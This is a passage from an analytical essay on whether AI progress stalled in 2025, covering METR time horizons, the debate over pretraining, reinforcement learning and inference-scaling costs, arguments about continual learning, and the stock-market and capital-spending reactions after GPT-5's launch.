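A 50% success rate is too low for much real work. METR notes that some tasks are worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially when mistakes are damaging and hard to spot. Measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves, and nobody has such a collection. The 80% horizon of 25 minutes was closer to what an ordinary user would call reliable, although one failure in five is still a high rate.

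Tasks in the suite are also cleaner than most jobs. They come with complete instructions and a clear definition of success, and the model never has to ask a colleague what the customer wants. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a situation that changes during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on clean ones of the same length. But they had improved at about the same rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messy ones. This is some evidence that progress was not limited to clean tasks, though even the messiest tasks had to be gradable by a program.

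Horizons vary widely between kinds of work. METR found roughly similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. A model that can manage two-hour programming tasks might therefore manage only one to three minutes of clicking through a website. Wildeford considered GPT-5 exactly on trend but still found the progress on booking flights and hotels underwhelming. Because horizons vary this much, both judgements can be right, and a programmer can find GPT-5 astonishing while an office manager cannot get it to fill in a form.

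Even within software, a task's length in human hours does not always predict whether AI can do it. OpenAI tested models on paid freelance jobs and found that a job's price was unrelated to the models' success rate. Price should roughly indicate how long a job takes, and a METR researcher writes that he still does not know why it didn't predict success. METR's estimates of human time are least certain for the longest tasks, because it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 in its revised suite. Another METR researcher has pointed out that a consistent error in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

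Claim 3, that models were not becoming more useful at work in step with their test scores, had much better support in 2025 than claim 1. Programmers who knew their projects well worked more slowly with AI, and reviewers rejected most of the AI-written code that had passed its tests. But claim 3 is about how AI's usefulness was changing, and these findings only measure it at one point in time. A tool that slowed experts down by 19% in early 2025 might have slowed them down by 40% a year earlier, which would mean it was improving quickly even though it was still not worth using.

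## The dispute over pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference scaling

Test scores can show that models improved in 2025, but not whether they could keep improving. That depended on what was causing the improvement, and the companies kept most of the relevant figures secret. Outsiders had to rely on published charts, prices and rumours, so nearly every number in this dispute is a rough estimate.

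### Why GPT-5 was a poor test of pretraining

Claim 2 was that adding pretraining compute improved models less than it used to. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), published on 26 September. GPT-5 would have been good evidence for the claim if OpenAI had used far more pretraining compute than for GPT-4.5 and the model had improved little. Each earlier whole-number version of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. To continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 arithmetic operations in pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

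According to Epoch AI, the methods behind reasoning models made post-training so much more productive that a developer could cut pretraining about tenfold and still get the same performance. Until about September 2024, most developers had used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In Epoch AI's illustrative example, GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would produce an equally good model, for $22 million instead of $202 million. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

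OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the training tasks. Each reinforcement learning attempt takes more compute with a larger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic was ahead in programming. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as a disaster.

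The estimate could be wrong because OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size or the amount of text it learned from, and training compute depends on both. GPT-5's low price suggests a small model, but a small model trained on an enormous amount of text can use as much compute as a large one. It is also unclear which compute to count. If OpenAI used a large model to write training material for GPT-5, some of the large model's compute arguably belongs in GPT-5's total.

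Even if the estimate is right, it covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and its *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of the company's 2024 compute went to experiments. OpenAI had found a better use for the money than a larger pretraining run, so GPT-5 is not evidence of what such a run would have achieved. This also weakens Newport's version of the argument, in which the companies turned to post-training because scaling had failed.

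GPT-4.5 is a better test, since it probably used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, used eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024 to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. The models had between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters and were all built within a few months of each other, so presumably with similar methods. GPT-4.5 scored at least as well as the post estimated a model with ten times GPT-4's compute would.

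This is only moderately good evidence. OpenAI had about two years after GPT-4 to improve its data and methods, which would have raised GPT-4.5's scores even if extra compute had begun to help less. Still, the evidence counts against the idea that pretraining had suddenly stopped working. It is much easier to defend the weaker form of claim 2, that in early 2025 a dollar spent on reinforcement learning improved models more than a dollar spent on pretraining.

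### Better reasoning or longer thinking?

Continued progress then depended on how much the new methods could improve models. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, examined this in a series of essays that provided much of the technical case for pessimism in late 2025.

Reinforcement learning had improved reasoning models by making them better at reasoning and by letting them reason for much longer. Only the longer reasoning adds to the cost of answering each question. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, published on 3 October, Ord tried to work out how much each had contributed.

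To compare a reasoning model with the ordinary model it came from, he chose Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assumed that Anthropic had built it from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, and used the plot to estimate how well it would do if it wrote no more than the older model. He counted the difference between that score and the older model's score as the gain from better reasoning, and attributed everything the reasoning model gained by writing more to longer thinking.

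| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's. Two Epoch AI researchers, Anson Ho and Arden Berg, had earlier used the same data and suggested that training and longer answers each contributed about half of the gain. They measured the effect of training by switching off the reasoning model's thinking, but the model still wrote about twice as much as the older one. Part of the gain they credited to training therefore came from length, which Ord's method corrects for. His result comes from one pair of models from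 one company.

Ord's split shows which gains require extra computation on every question, but it does not show that training contributed only 8% of the improvement on the mock AIME. The older model would probably have gained very little from 30 times as many tokens, because it had not learned to check its work or abandon a failing approach. Reinforcement learning taught the new model to use the extra length. Ord accepts this, and thinks that making longer reasoning useful may turn out to be reinforcement learning's most important legacy.

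### Why the first hundredfold was the cheap one

A chart in OpenAI's announcement of o1 showed the model's score on a mathematics competition rising from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much thinking. The horizontal axis was logarithmic, so each equal step multiplied the amount of thinking by the same factor, which makes it easy to overlook how fast the cost grows. If a quick answer costs one cent, a hundredfold increase in thinking raises the cost to $1, a second to $100 and a third to $10,000. Hardly anyone would pay $100 for help with an email, though many people would pay $1 for the solution to a hard problem.

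In January 2026 Wiblin made the same point about chips. He said companies could go from no thinking time to about a minute, but the world did not have enough chips to give every ordinary question ten minutes or a hundred. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's analysis *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also found that more thinking stopped improving performance beyond a certain number of tokens.

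A company could avoid these recurring costs by spending more on reinforcement learning instead. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) uses a second chart from the o1 announcement to estimate how much compute this would take. On this chart, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the improvement from 100 times as much thinking. Going from 20% to 80% through training would therefore take about 10,000 times as much compute. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate, as the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

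Reinforcement learning had nevertheless been a bargain, because the companies started with so little of it. Suppose pretraining costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 1:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | – |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09 times |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |

Each row represents the same improvement in the model, but the last costs far more than the others. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached the third row in July 2025. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind, with perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase left after GPT-5. Epoch AI had reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. It cited an estimate that companies could increase this kind of training tenfold every four months, but did not expect such growth to last much more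 than a year.

Ord also estimated that matching the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 through reinforcement learning alone would take a million times as much of it. xAI would have to replace each of the 200,000 chips in its data centre with five data centres the size of the original, then run them on five years' worth of the world's electricity. The estimate combines several rough conversion rates, so it could be wrong by a large factor, but even a thousandth of that amount would not have been feasible in 2025.

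### What a model learns from a long attempt

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) explains why reinforcement learning needs so much compute. Ord measures how much a model can learn in bits, where one bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers.

In pretraining, the model predicts each token of a text and then sees the correct one. A well-trained model can predict most tokens of ordinary text fairly well, so seeing the correct one adds only about 3 bits of new information per token, or about 30,000 bits over 10,000 tokens.

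Now suppose the model writes 10,000 tokens in an attempt to solve a mathematics problem, and a program marks its final answer right or wrong. If p is the model's chance of success, the average information in that mark is

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is one half. If the model succeeds a tenth of the time, the mark provides about 0.47 bits, and if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, about 0.08. Even at the 1-bit maximum, pretraining provides 30,000 times as much information for the same number of tokens. Longer tasks widen the gap. Ord guesses that an AI agent might write a million tokens on a job that takes a person an hour and a half. Pretraining on a million tokens would provide about 3 million bits, while the single mark at the end of the job would still provide at most 1.

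These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. Much of the information in ordinary text is useless, such as the exact wording of a hasty message-board comment, whereas whether a program worked is always useful to know. Developers can also give partial credit. If the number of bits were all that mattered, o1 could hardly have improved so much on such a small budget.

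Ord guessed that the difference shows up as a lack of breadth. Reinforcement learning can make a system superb at one thing without making it good at others. DeepMind used it to build a program that played Go better than any person but couldn't play noughts and crosses. Pretraining covers everything people write about, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that OpenAI had not planned or even noticed. Ord expected fewer such surprises from reasoning models. If he is right, a higher score in mathematics is now weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than it was in 2023.

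This would explain claim 3, the gap between test scores and usefulness at work. It also fits Wiblin's recollection that the new models in 2025 were much better at mathematics and code but had not become able to book a flight or organise an event. But nobody outside the companies has measured how far skills learned on checkable tasks spread to other work. In July 2026 Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, still called this one of the main unknowns.

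### Was thinking becoming too expensive?

On 22 December, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* applied the argument about cost to METR's time horizons. METR measures the best a model can do, so it spends freely on each one. Longer horizons might therefore partly reflect higher spending. Ord used a METR chart of performance against spending to calculate what each model cost per hour of human work it replaced. A human programmer cost about $120 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, which were close to the limit of its ability. o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit, a task length at which it failed half the time.

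If these figures are right, the longest horizons of 2025 were demonstrated at prices few customers would pay. Ord cautioned, however, that the chart covered only a few models and that METR seemed to have estimated OpenAI's prices from those of o1, which could make o3 and GPT-5 look several times too expensive.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, offers a different reason for the growing bills: a bigger job takes more work, whoever does it. Suppose a person costs $100 an hour. One model does a one-hour job for $3, and its successor does a four-hour job for $12. The bill has quadrupled, but the AI still costs 3% as much as the person, and bills could keep growing this way indefinitely. If the successor's bill were $120, it would be 30% of the human cost, leaving little room for another such increase.

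The charts in that essay use made-up data, and it presents its claim that most progress in 2025 was of the sustainable kind only as a suspicion. Redwood later looked at real costs and, Wiblin reports, found that AI's cost on METR's tasks had stayed at around 3% of the human cost as the tasks grew longer. Wiblin had argued in January that AI was becoming uneconomical, but he partly took this back in July because of Redwood's result. He no longer expected the cost of thinking to hold back AI much in the next few years, though he noted that this was one analysis of one benchmark.

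Redwood's result does not necessarily contradict Ord's, because a model can be cheap on most of the jobs it completes and very expensive on the hardest ones. Ord's figures for GPT-5 and o3 come from near the point where extra spending stops helping. Redwood's result is more relevant to whether companies will find AI worth buying, since a business can give an AI the jobs it does cheaply and leave the rest to people.

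It also leaves an opportunity that Ord's figures had seemed to rule out. With a model at 3% of the human cost, a company could let it think about 30 times as long before it cost as much as a person. That might be worth doing for important research, although the gain could come only once and might be small. Other measurements of cost have been less encouraging. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's attempt to find the point at which AI agents become more expensive than people. Early results from a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible were underwhelming.

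Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objected that Ord had looked only at what new models cost at release. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, an answer that had become a hundred times more expensive would return to its old price in two to three years. Thinking time could then rise a hundredfold again, though more slowly than the first time. Benchmarks may exaggerate the savings, because small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on tests than in unfamiliar situations.

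Epoch AI also doubted Ord's figure of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the bottom axis of its charts, and Ord had only a few points for estimating the slopes. Better methods could also change the slopes. In one study, at a much smaller scale, a newer form of reinforcement learning improved more than twice as much as a standard one for each tenfold increase in compute. If the same were true of the largest models, the 10,000-fold increase would fall to a hundredfold, and extra training would be as effective as extra thinking. Nobody outside the companies knows whether it is, so Ord's calculation is best taken as an estimate of how much compute the methods of 2025 would need.

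### Missing abilities

Other sceptics thought language models lacked something that more compute would not provide. This is the technical argument for claim 4, that such systems would not soon reach AGI.

Dwarkesh Patel made the most influential version of the argument two months before GPT-5, in an essay on his Dwarkesh Podcast website (2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools to tidy transcripts and choose clips, and he rated the models 5 out of 10 at these jobs. His main complaint was that they never got better. His human editors noticed small things, learned what he and the audience liked, and improved every month. A model might pick up his preferences during a conversation, but it lost them when the conversation ended.

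Patel said the models lacked continual learning. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student home after a mistake and expecting the next one to play well from notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. Patel thought that if AI progress stopped, fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear, because the models could do many separate tasks but could not get better at a job with experience. He did not think progress had stopped, though, and he was impressed by how well o3 reasoned.

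Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, replied that people probably learn at work through something like reinforcement learning, by noticing that something went well or badly and then adjusting. AI systems were worse at judging their own work and needed many more examples, but they were improving at both. He also doubted that continual learning was the main obstacle in most jobs. When AI agents failed at programming tasks that took a person three hours, they usually did so because they were confused or bad at working independently. He seems right about self-contained tasks, but Patel's argument is stronger for jobs in which an employee's value comes from knowing one company well, as with the software maintainers who outpaced contractors in METR's tests.

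Richard Sutton went further in September, in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*. Sutton had helped found reinforcement learning, and his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* was often cited in support of scaling up language models because it argued that general methods that use more compute eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Sutton thought that language models might themselves be beaten in this way, since they learn from what people have written. In his view, a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. It has no goal outside the text and does not change when a user's reply is unexpected. He wanted systems that learn from the consequences of their own actions throughout their lives, as a squirrel does.

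Patel noted that a language model trained by reinforcement learning had performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is different, because one can calculate the consequences of a mathematical assumption but has to learn about the physical world from experience. That answers the mathematics example but doesn't address programming. A model that writes code, runs it and gets a reward if it works is learning from consequences much as Sutton recommends, at least until training ends. His criticism applies best to pretraining and to finished models that no longer learn. He later co-founded a company to build agents that keep learning. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* gives his estimate that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

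On 17 October Patel published an interview with Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, under the title "AGI is still a decade away". Willison points out that Karpathy used "agent" to mean something one could hire like an employee or an intern, while many people were already using the word for much simpler programs. Karpathy also called the remaining problems "tractable", so he was disputing how long they would take to solve, not saying that AI was stuck. Within about two months he had changed his mind about how useful coding agents were.

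Ilya Sutskever's interview, titled "We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research", followed on 25 November. The title attracted attention because he had co-founded OpenAI and had been one of the best-known believers in scaling. He said that the models generalise "dramatically worse than people", which is close to Ord's worry about breadth. Taken literally, the title supports a version of claim 2, but it also implies that progress would continue through new ideas.

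In a December essay, which Grilo (2026) reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel added an argument based on the companies' behaviour. They were spending heavily to train particular skills into their models. Patel thought this would be pointless if they were about to build a system that could learn like a person, because that system could pick up the skills on the job. But a company might reasonably pay for such training even if it expected a better learner within a few years, since it could sell the improved model in the meantime.

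Events in late 2025 partly tested these arguments. In December many programmers began handing whole projects to AI agents, although Wiblin could see no progress on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles. He attributes this to further training, which had made mistakes rarer. Small improvements in reliability matter a great deal in long jobs. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish only 37% of jobs, while one that is right 99.9% of the time will finish 90%. Coding agents therefore became useful without the missing abilities, though these may still be needed for the kind of employee that Patel and Karpathy had described.

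### Gemini 3 and Claude Mythos

When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, wrote on X that its improvement over Gemini 2.5 came mainly from better pretraining and better post-training, and that he saw no sign of a wall. Vinyals had an interest in saying so, and Google did not publish the figures needed to check his claim. If true, it shows that pretraining could still produce gains, but those gains might have come from better data or model design rather than extra compute.

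Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, is more relevant to scale, but the evidence is indirect. Wiblin describes an Anthropic chart, based on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, that shows Claude models improving steadily for two years and then making about six months' progress in three months with Mythos. Anthropic has not published the model's size, but Wiblin thinks the most likely reason for the jump is that the company pretrained a much larger model from scratch. He repeats a rumour that Mythos had about five times as many parameters as the previous Opus models.

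Over the next two months, as Anthropic developed Mythos Preview into Mythos 5, improvement returned to roughly its earlier rate. This fits a larger pretraining run, which would be expected to produce a single jump followed by the old trend. If AI had instead begun to speed up Anthropic's research, progress should have stayed fast, since the staff were now using Mythos in their work. Wiblin acknowledges that two data points are not enough to settle the matter.

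If he is right, extra pretraining still worked in 2026, and the strong form of claim 2 was wrong. But a model perhaps five times as large, and more expensive to run, put Anthropic only about three months ahead of its usual pace. That is consistent with the diminishing returns that Kaplan and colleagues described in 2020. It also fits Epoch AI's September 2025 forecast that companies would return to larger training runs once they had used up the cheap gains from reinforcement learning.

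## What the claim did to share prices and AI spending

Investors stood to lose a lot of money if AI progress stalled. In August 2025 the most valuable company in the world was Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use to train and run their models. A handful of technology firms made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Anyone who concluded from GPT-5 that AI had stalled could have sold these shares within minutes.

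### The week after the launch

The S&P 500 set a record high the week after GPT-5 came out on 7 August. The *Financial Times* article *Is AI hitting a wall?* (Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2025) did much to spread the stall narrative, but it also described investors as largely untroubled by it. It reported that Nvidia's value had risen by about a quarter in three months to $4.4 trillion, close to its all-time high, and that shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's biggest backers, had gained more than 50% in a month. Start-up valuations were still soaring, and OpenAI was discussing a valuation of $500 billion. Most of these gains came before GPT-5, so they show that the launch had not scared investors off, but not that investors admired the model.

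Mowshowitz compared GPT-5 with DeepSeek's R1, which had sent Nvidia's shares down 17% in one day in January. He wrote that the stock market "actually was smart this time and shrugged it off", and took this as a hint that the pessimists were wrong. The January fall shows that investors do sell on news about AI models when they think it matters.

A share price reflects expected profits, and a company can make large profits from technology that has stopped improving. Heikkilä and colleagues found that investors cared more about the growth of ChatGPT, which had raised OpenAI's annual recurring revenue to $12 billion, than about the prospect of AGI. Someone who held shares for that reason could have believed that progress had stalled and still kept them. The market's calm after the launch of GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence about AI capabilities, though it shows that the launch caused no immediate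 panic.

### The falls of 19 and 20 August

Share prices fell on Tuesday 19 August, eight trading days after the launch. The Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, lost 1.4%, its biggest one-day drop in three weeks, while the S&P 500 lost 0.7%. Fortune (2025) lists the day's larger losses: 3.5% for Nvidia, 5.4% for the rival chipmaker AMD, 5.9% for Oracle and 9.4% for Palantir, which sells data-analysis software. Nvidia's fall reduced its market value by roughly $150 billion.

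The selling then spread to Asia, where SoftBank lost more than 7% and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC lost 4.2%, according to Nolan's *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of ‘bubble’ in AI* (2025). Shares fell again when New York reopened on Wednesday. By mid-morning, Palantir was down another 9.3% and the Nasdaq was down 1.8%, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia, Palantir and Other AI Stars Keep Falling Sharply* (2025). Shares recovered some of these losses within hours. A later version of the story, which Value the Markets carried as *Wall Street falls as Nvidia, Palantir and other AI stars keep sinking*, puts Palantir's loss at 4.7%.

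The falls followed large gains. Nvidia was up 35.5% for the year before Tuesday's fall and about 31% after it. If SoftBank's shares had gained 50% in a month, they were still up about 40% after falling 7%.

Journalists mostly blamed a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a remark by Sam Altman. Neither was about how quickly AI models were improving.

### The MIT report

The study came from NANDA, an MIT project that develops ways for AI agents to work together. Between January and June 2025, Challapally, Pease and colleagues interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects for *The GenAI Divide* (2025). The study became famous for the claim in its summary that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI.

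The number seems to come from a chart of how far organisations had got with AI tools built for a particular task, such as analysing contracts. The same chart covers general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT:

| Stage reached | Task-specific tools | General-purpose chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 60% | 80% |
| Ran a pilot | 20% | 50% |
| Successfully implemented | 5% | 40% |

Wiblin pointed out in 2026 that 80% of the organisations in the chart never piloted a task-specific tool, so the chart does not show that 95% of AI pilots were failing, as most headlines had claimed it did. Of the 20% that did pilot one, a quarter succeeded, compared with four-fifths of those that piloted chatbots. Challapally and colleagues made the same mistake as the headlines when they wrote of a "95% failure rate" for enterprise AI.

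Challapally and colleagues also define success in two ways. Beside the chart, they count a task-specific tool as successful if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, they require use beyond the pilot stage with measurable targets, and they measure the return six months after the pilot. A tool that staff love but whose effect nobody has measured could pass the first test and fail the second, and one that takes a year to pay for itself might fail both. They acknowledge that six months may be too short and that their figures are only "directionally accurate".

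Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, complained that the report never explained how it arrived at 95%, according to LeadDev's *If 95% of generative AI pilots fail, what's going wrong?* (2025). Wiblin suspects that the 5% comes from the 52 interviews alone, which would mean only two or three organisations succeeded. If three of the 52 did, the usual margin of error would put the true share between about 1% and 16%.

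Hardly anyone could check this at the time. The story spread through an article that Fortune (2025) published on 18 August. According to Wiblin, the article said the study drew on 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, and its link to the report led to a form for requesting a copy. He also objects that the people behind the study were developing AI agent systems and recommended such systems, including NANDA, as the remedy. He doesn't accuse them of dishonesty, and their interest doesn't prove them wrong, but it is a good reason to want a clearer account of their method than they gave.

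The study did not compare newer models with older ones, so it is not evidence for claim 1. Earlier surveys had also found high failure rates. Fortune (2025) reports that the consultancy Capgemini found in 2023 that 88% of AI pilots never reached production, and that S&P Global found in 2025 that companies had abandoned 42% of their generative AI pilots. These surveys measured different things, so their figures can't be used to show a trend.

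Challapally and colleagues slightly understated the models' weaknesses when they wrote that the divide between successes and failures did not seem to be "driven by model quality". In their survey, concern about output quality ranked second among the barriers, behind unwillingness to adopt new tools. The main fault they found was that AI tools did not retain feedback or adapt to a company's way of working, which is close to Patel's complaint that models lack continual learning. One lawyer they interviewed preferred ChatGPT to a $50,000 contract tool for first drafts, but would not use ChatGPT for important contracts because it repeated mistakes and did not retain her clients' preferences.

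The study gives some support to claim 3, that AI was less useful at work than its test scores suggested. But that support is mixed, because workers at more than 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used their own AI tools, whether or not their employer had paid for one.

### Altman's bubble remark

Altman made his remark on Thursday 14 August, at the dinner where he also admitted that OpenAI had botched the GPT-5 launch. Asked about the market, he compared it to the dotcom boom of the 1990s. He thought investors as a whole were "overexcited about AI" and that someone would lose a "phenomenal amount of money". Tairov quotes another part of his answer, in which he called AI the most important development in a very long time.

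Shares in an AI company can be overpriced even if the technology works as promised. Suppose investors pay $100 for a share because they expect the company to earn $5 a share each year from AI. The technology does everything its engineers promised, but so do three competitors' products, and the resulting price war cuts those earnings to $2 a share, so $100 was far too much to pay.

Altman did not act as if he expected AI to stop improving. Ars Technica's *Is the AI bubble about to pop?* notes that OpenAI was negotiating a sale of existing shares at a $500 billion valuation, up from $300 billion a few months earlier. At the same dinner, he predicted trillions of dollars of spending on data centres. When he spoke of a bubble, he was talking about prices, even if one could call him hypocritical or suspect him of wanting to frighten investors away from his competitors.

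Readers could easily combine these stories into a simple one in which GPT-5 disappointed, companies found AI useless, OpenAI's chief executive admitted it was a bubble, and investors agreed. The bubble remark, the apology for GPT-5 and the half-quoted line that chatbots were "not going to get much better" all came from the same dinner, and Roytburg covered the apology and the possible bubble in one article on 18 August. The MIT story appeared the same day, and shares fell the next day. By the weekend, an NPR presenter was asking Newport about the MIT figure in an interview about whether AI had stopped improving.

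### What caused the August fall?

Economists test such stories with an event study. They choose a short window around a piece of news and compare a share's return with what one would normally expect on a day when the whole market moved as it did:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is how strongly it tends to move with the market. As an illustration, if Nvidia's α were zero and its β were 2, the S&P 500's 0.7% fall on 19 August would imply a 1.4% fall in Nvidia. Nvidia fell 3.5%, so the other 2.1 percentage points would come from something particular to Nvidia or to AI shares.

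The calculation cannot identify the cause, because it cannot separate the effects of news that arrives in the same window. The MIT story and Altman's remark were both circulating. Nvidia was due to report its profits the following week, and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell was to give a speech on Friday that might signal lower interest rates. The S&P 500 had begun to slip on 15 August, before the MIT story appeared. Wednesday's loss was its fourth in a row, though the first ones were tiny.

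People in finance disagreed about the cause. An unnamed trader told the *Financial Times* that the MIT story "scares people". Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi of the bank UBS also mentioned it, but the Associated Press called it only "one possible contributor", and a later version of the AP's story suggested that high prices might be the larger factor. Steve Sosnick of the broker Interactive Brokers thought that too many people owned the same popular shares, so prices dropped sharply when some of them sold. His explanation fits the losses well, since Palantir had more than doubled that year and fell hardest. The MIT story could still have started the selling.

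No published event study seems to isolate the August fall, but there are studies of model releases in general. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) looked at 29 releases by leading developers. They counted a company as exposed to AI if its shares tended to do well when people used AI models more, as measured by records of 380 trillion tokens. Over five days around a release, shares in the most exposed companies beat those in the least exposed by an average of 1.7%. After adjustment for other known patterns in share prices, the gap was 0.9% and only weakly significant. Investors seem to treat a typical release as good news for the most exposed companies, but the average doesn't show how they reacted to GPT-5.

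*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) covers 47 releases, including GPT-5. Björkegren mainly studied bond yields over the 15 trading days before and after each release, and found the results for share prices too noisy to conclude much from. For GPT-5, that window runs from 17 July to 28 August and includes the MIT report, the bubble remark, the sell-off and Powell's speech, so no method could isolate the effect of one disappointing model from that window alone.

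The claim that AI progress had stalled may have made investors more nervous, but there is no good evidence that it caused the fall in share prices. Investors who sold because of the MIT report were reacting to doubts about profits.

### Recovery, and the falls of November

The fall did not last. On 22 August Powell hinted at a cut in interest rates, and the S&P 500 rose 1.5%, twice as much as it had lost on the 19th. It closed at a new record on 28 August. Technology shares remained volatile, and the Nasdaq 100 lost 1.22% the next day, as Fortune (2025) reported. Technology shares then climbed for two months. On 29 October Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion, while many commentators still thought AI progress had stalled.

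November was worse. The Nasdaq fell about 3% in the first week of the month, its worst week since April. On 19 November Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $57 billion, up 62% on the year before. The Nasdaq rose more than 2% the next morning but closed down more than 2%. It lost about 1.5% over the month, its first monthly loss since March, while the S&P 500 hardly changed.

Investors' worries in November 2025 were mostly financial. Share prices were very high, a cut in interest rates looked less certain, and companies were borrowing heavily to build data centres. Competition caused one of the falls in Nvidia's share price, on 25 November, after a report that Meta might buy AI chips from Google, whose new Gemini 3 model had impressed people. By early 2026 investors were selling software shares because they feared AI was becoming too capable.

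### What the companies spent

Share prices reflect investors' views from day to day, while capital spending (money put into long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) reflects what managers will commit to for years. On the day of the August fall, Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were all still increasing their capital spending. The four companies gave more telling figures in late October, when they updated investors after almost three months of talk about a stall.

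| Company | Guidance in July 2025 | Update in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, for 2025 | $85 billion | $91–93 billion |
| Amazon, for 2025 | about $118 billion (implied) | about $125 billion |
| Meta, for 2025 | $66–72 billion | $70–72 billion |
| Microsoft, for July to September | more than $30 billion | $34.9 billion spent |

None of them cut back. Meta also warned that its spending would grow by notably more in 2026, and its shares fell 11% the next day. Meta went ahead with the spending even though its shareholders apparently worried that it was too much.

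The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025. After their first-quarter results in 2026, the *Financial Times* put their planned spending for that year at about $725 billion, up 77%, according to Tom's Hardware. In July 2026 Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune, and Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE.

This is strong evidence that the stall narrative did not stop companies from building data centres, but much weaker evidence that the narrative was false. Companies need chips to serve customers as well as to train new models, and Altman had said that OpenAI was short of them. Even if models had stopped improving in August, the four companies might still have needed more data centres to meet demand for existing models. They may also have feared falling behind one another. Nobody knows how much they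 would have spent if GPT-5 had been a great success.

### OpenAI's deals

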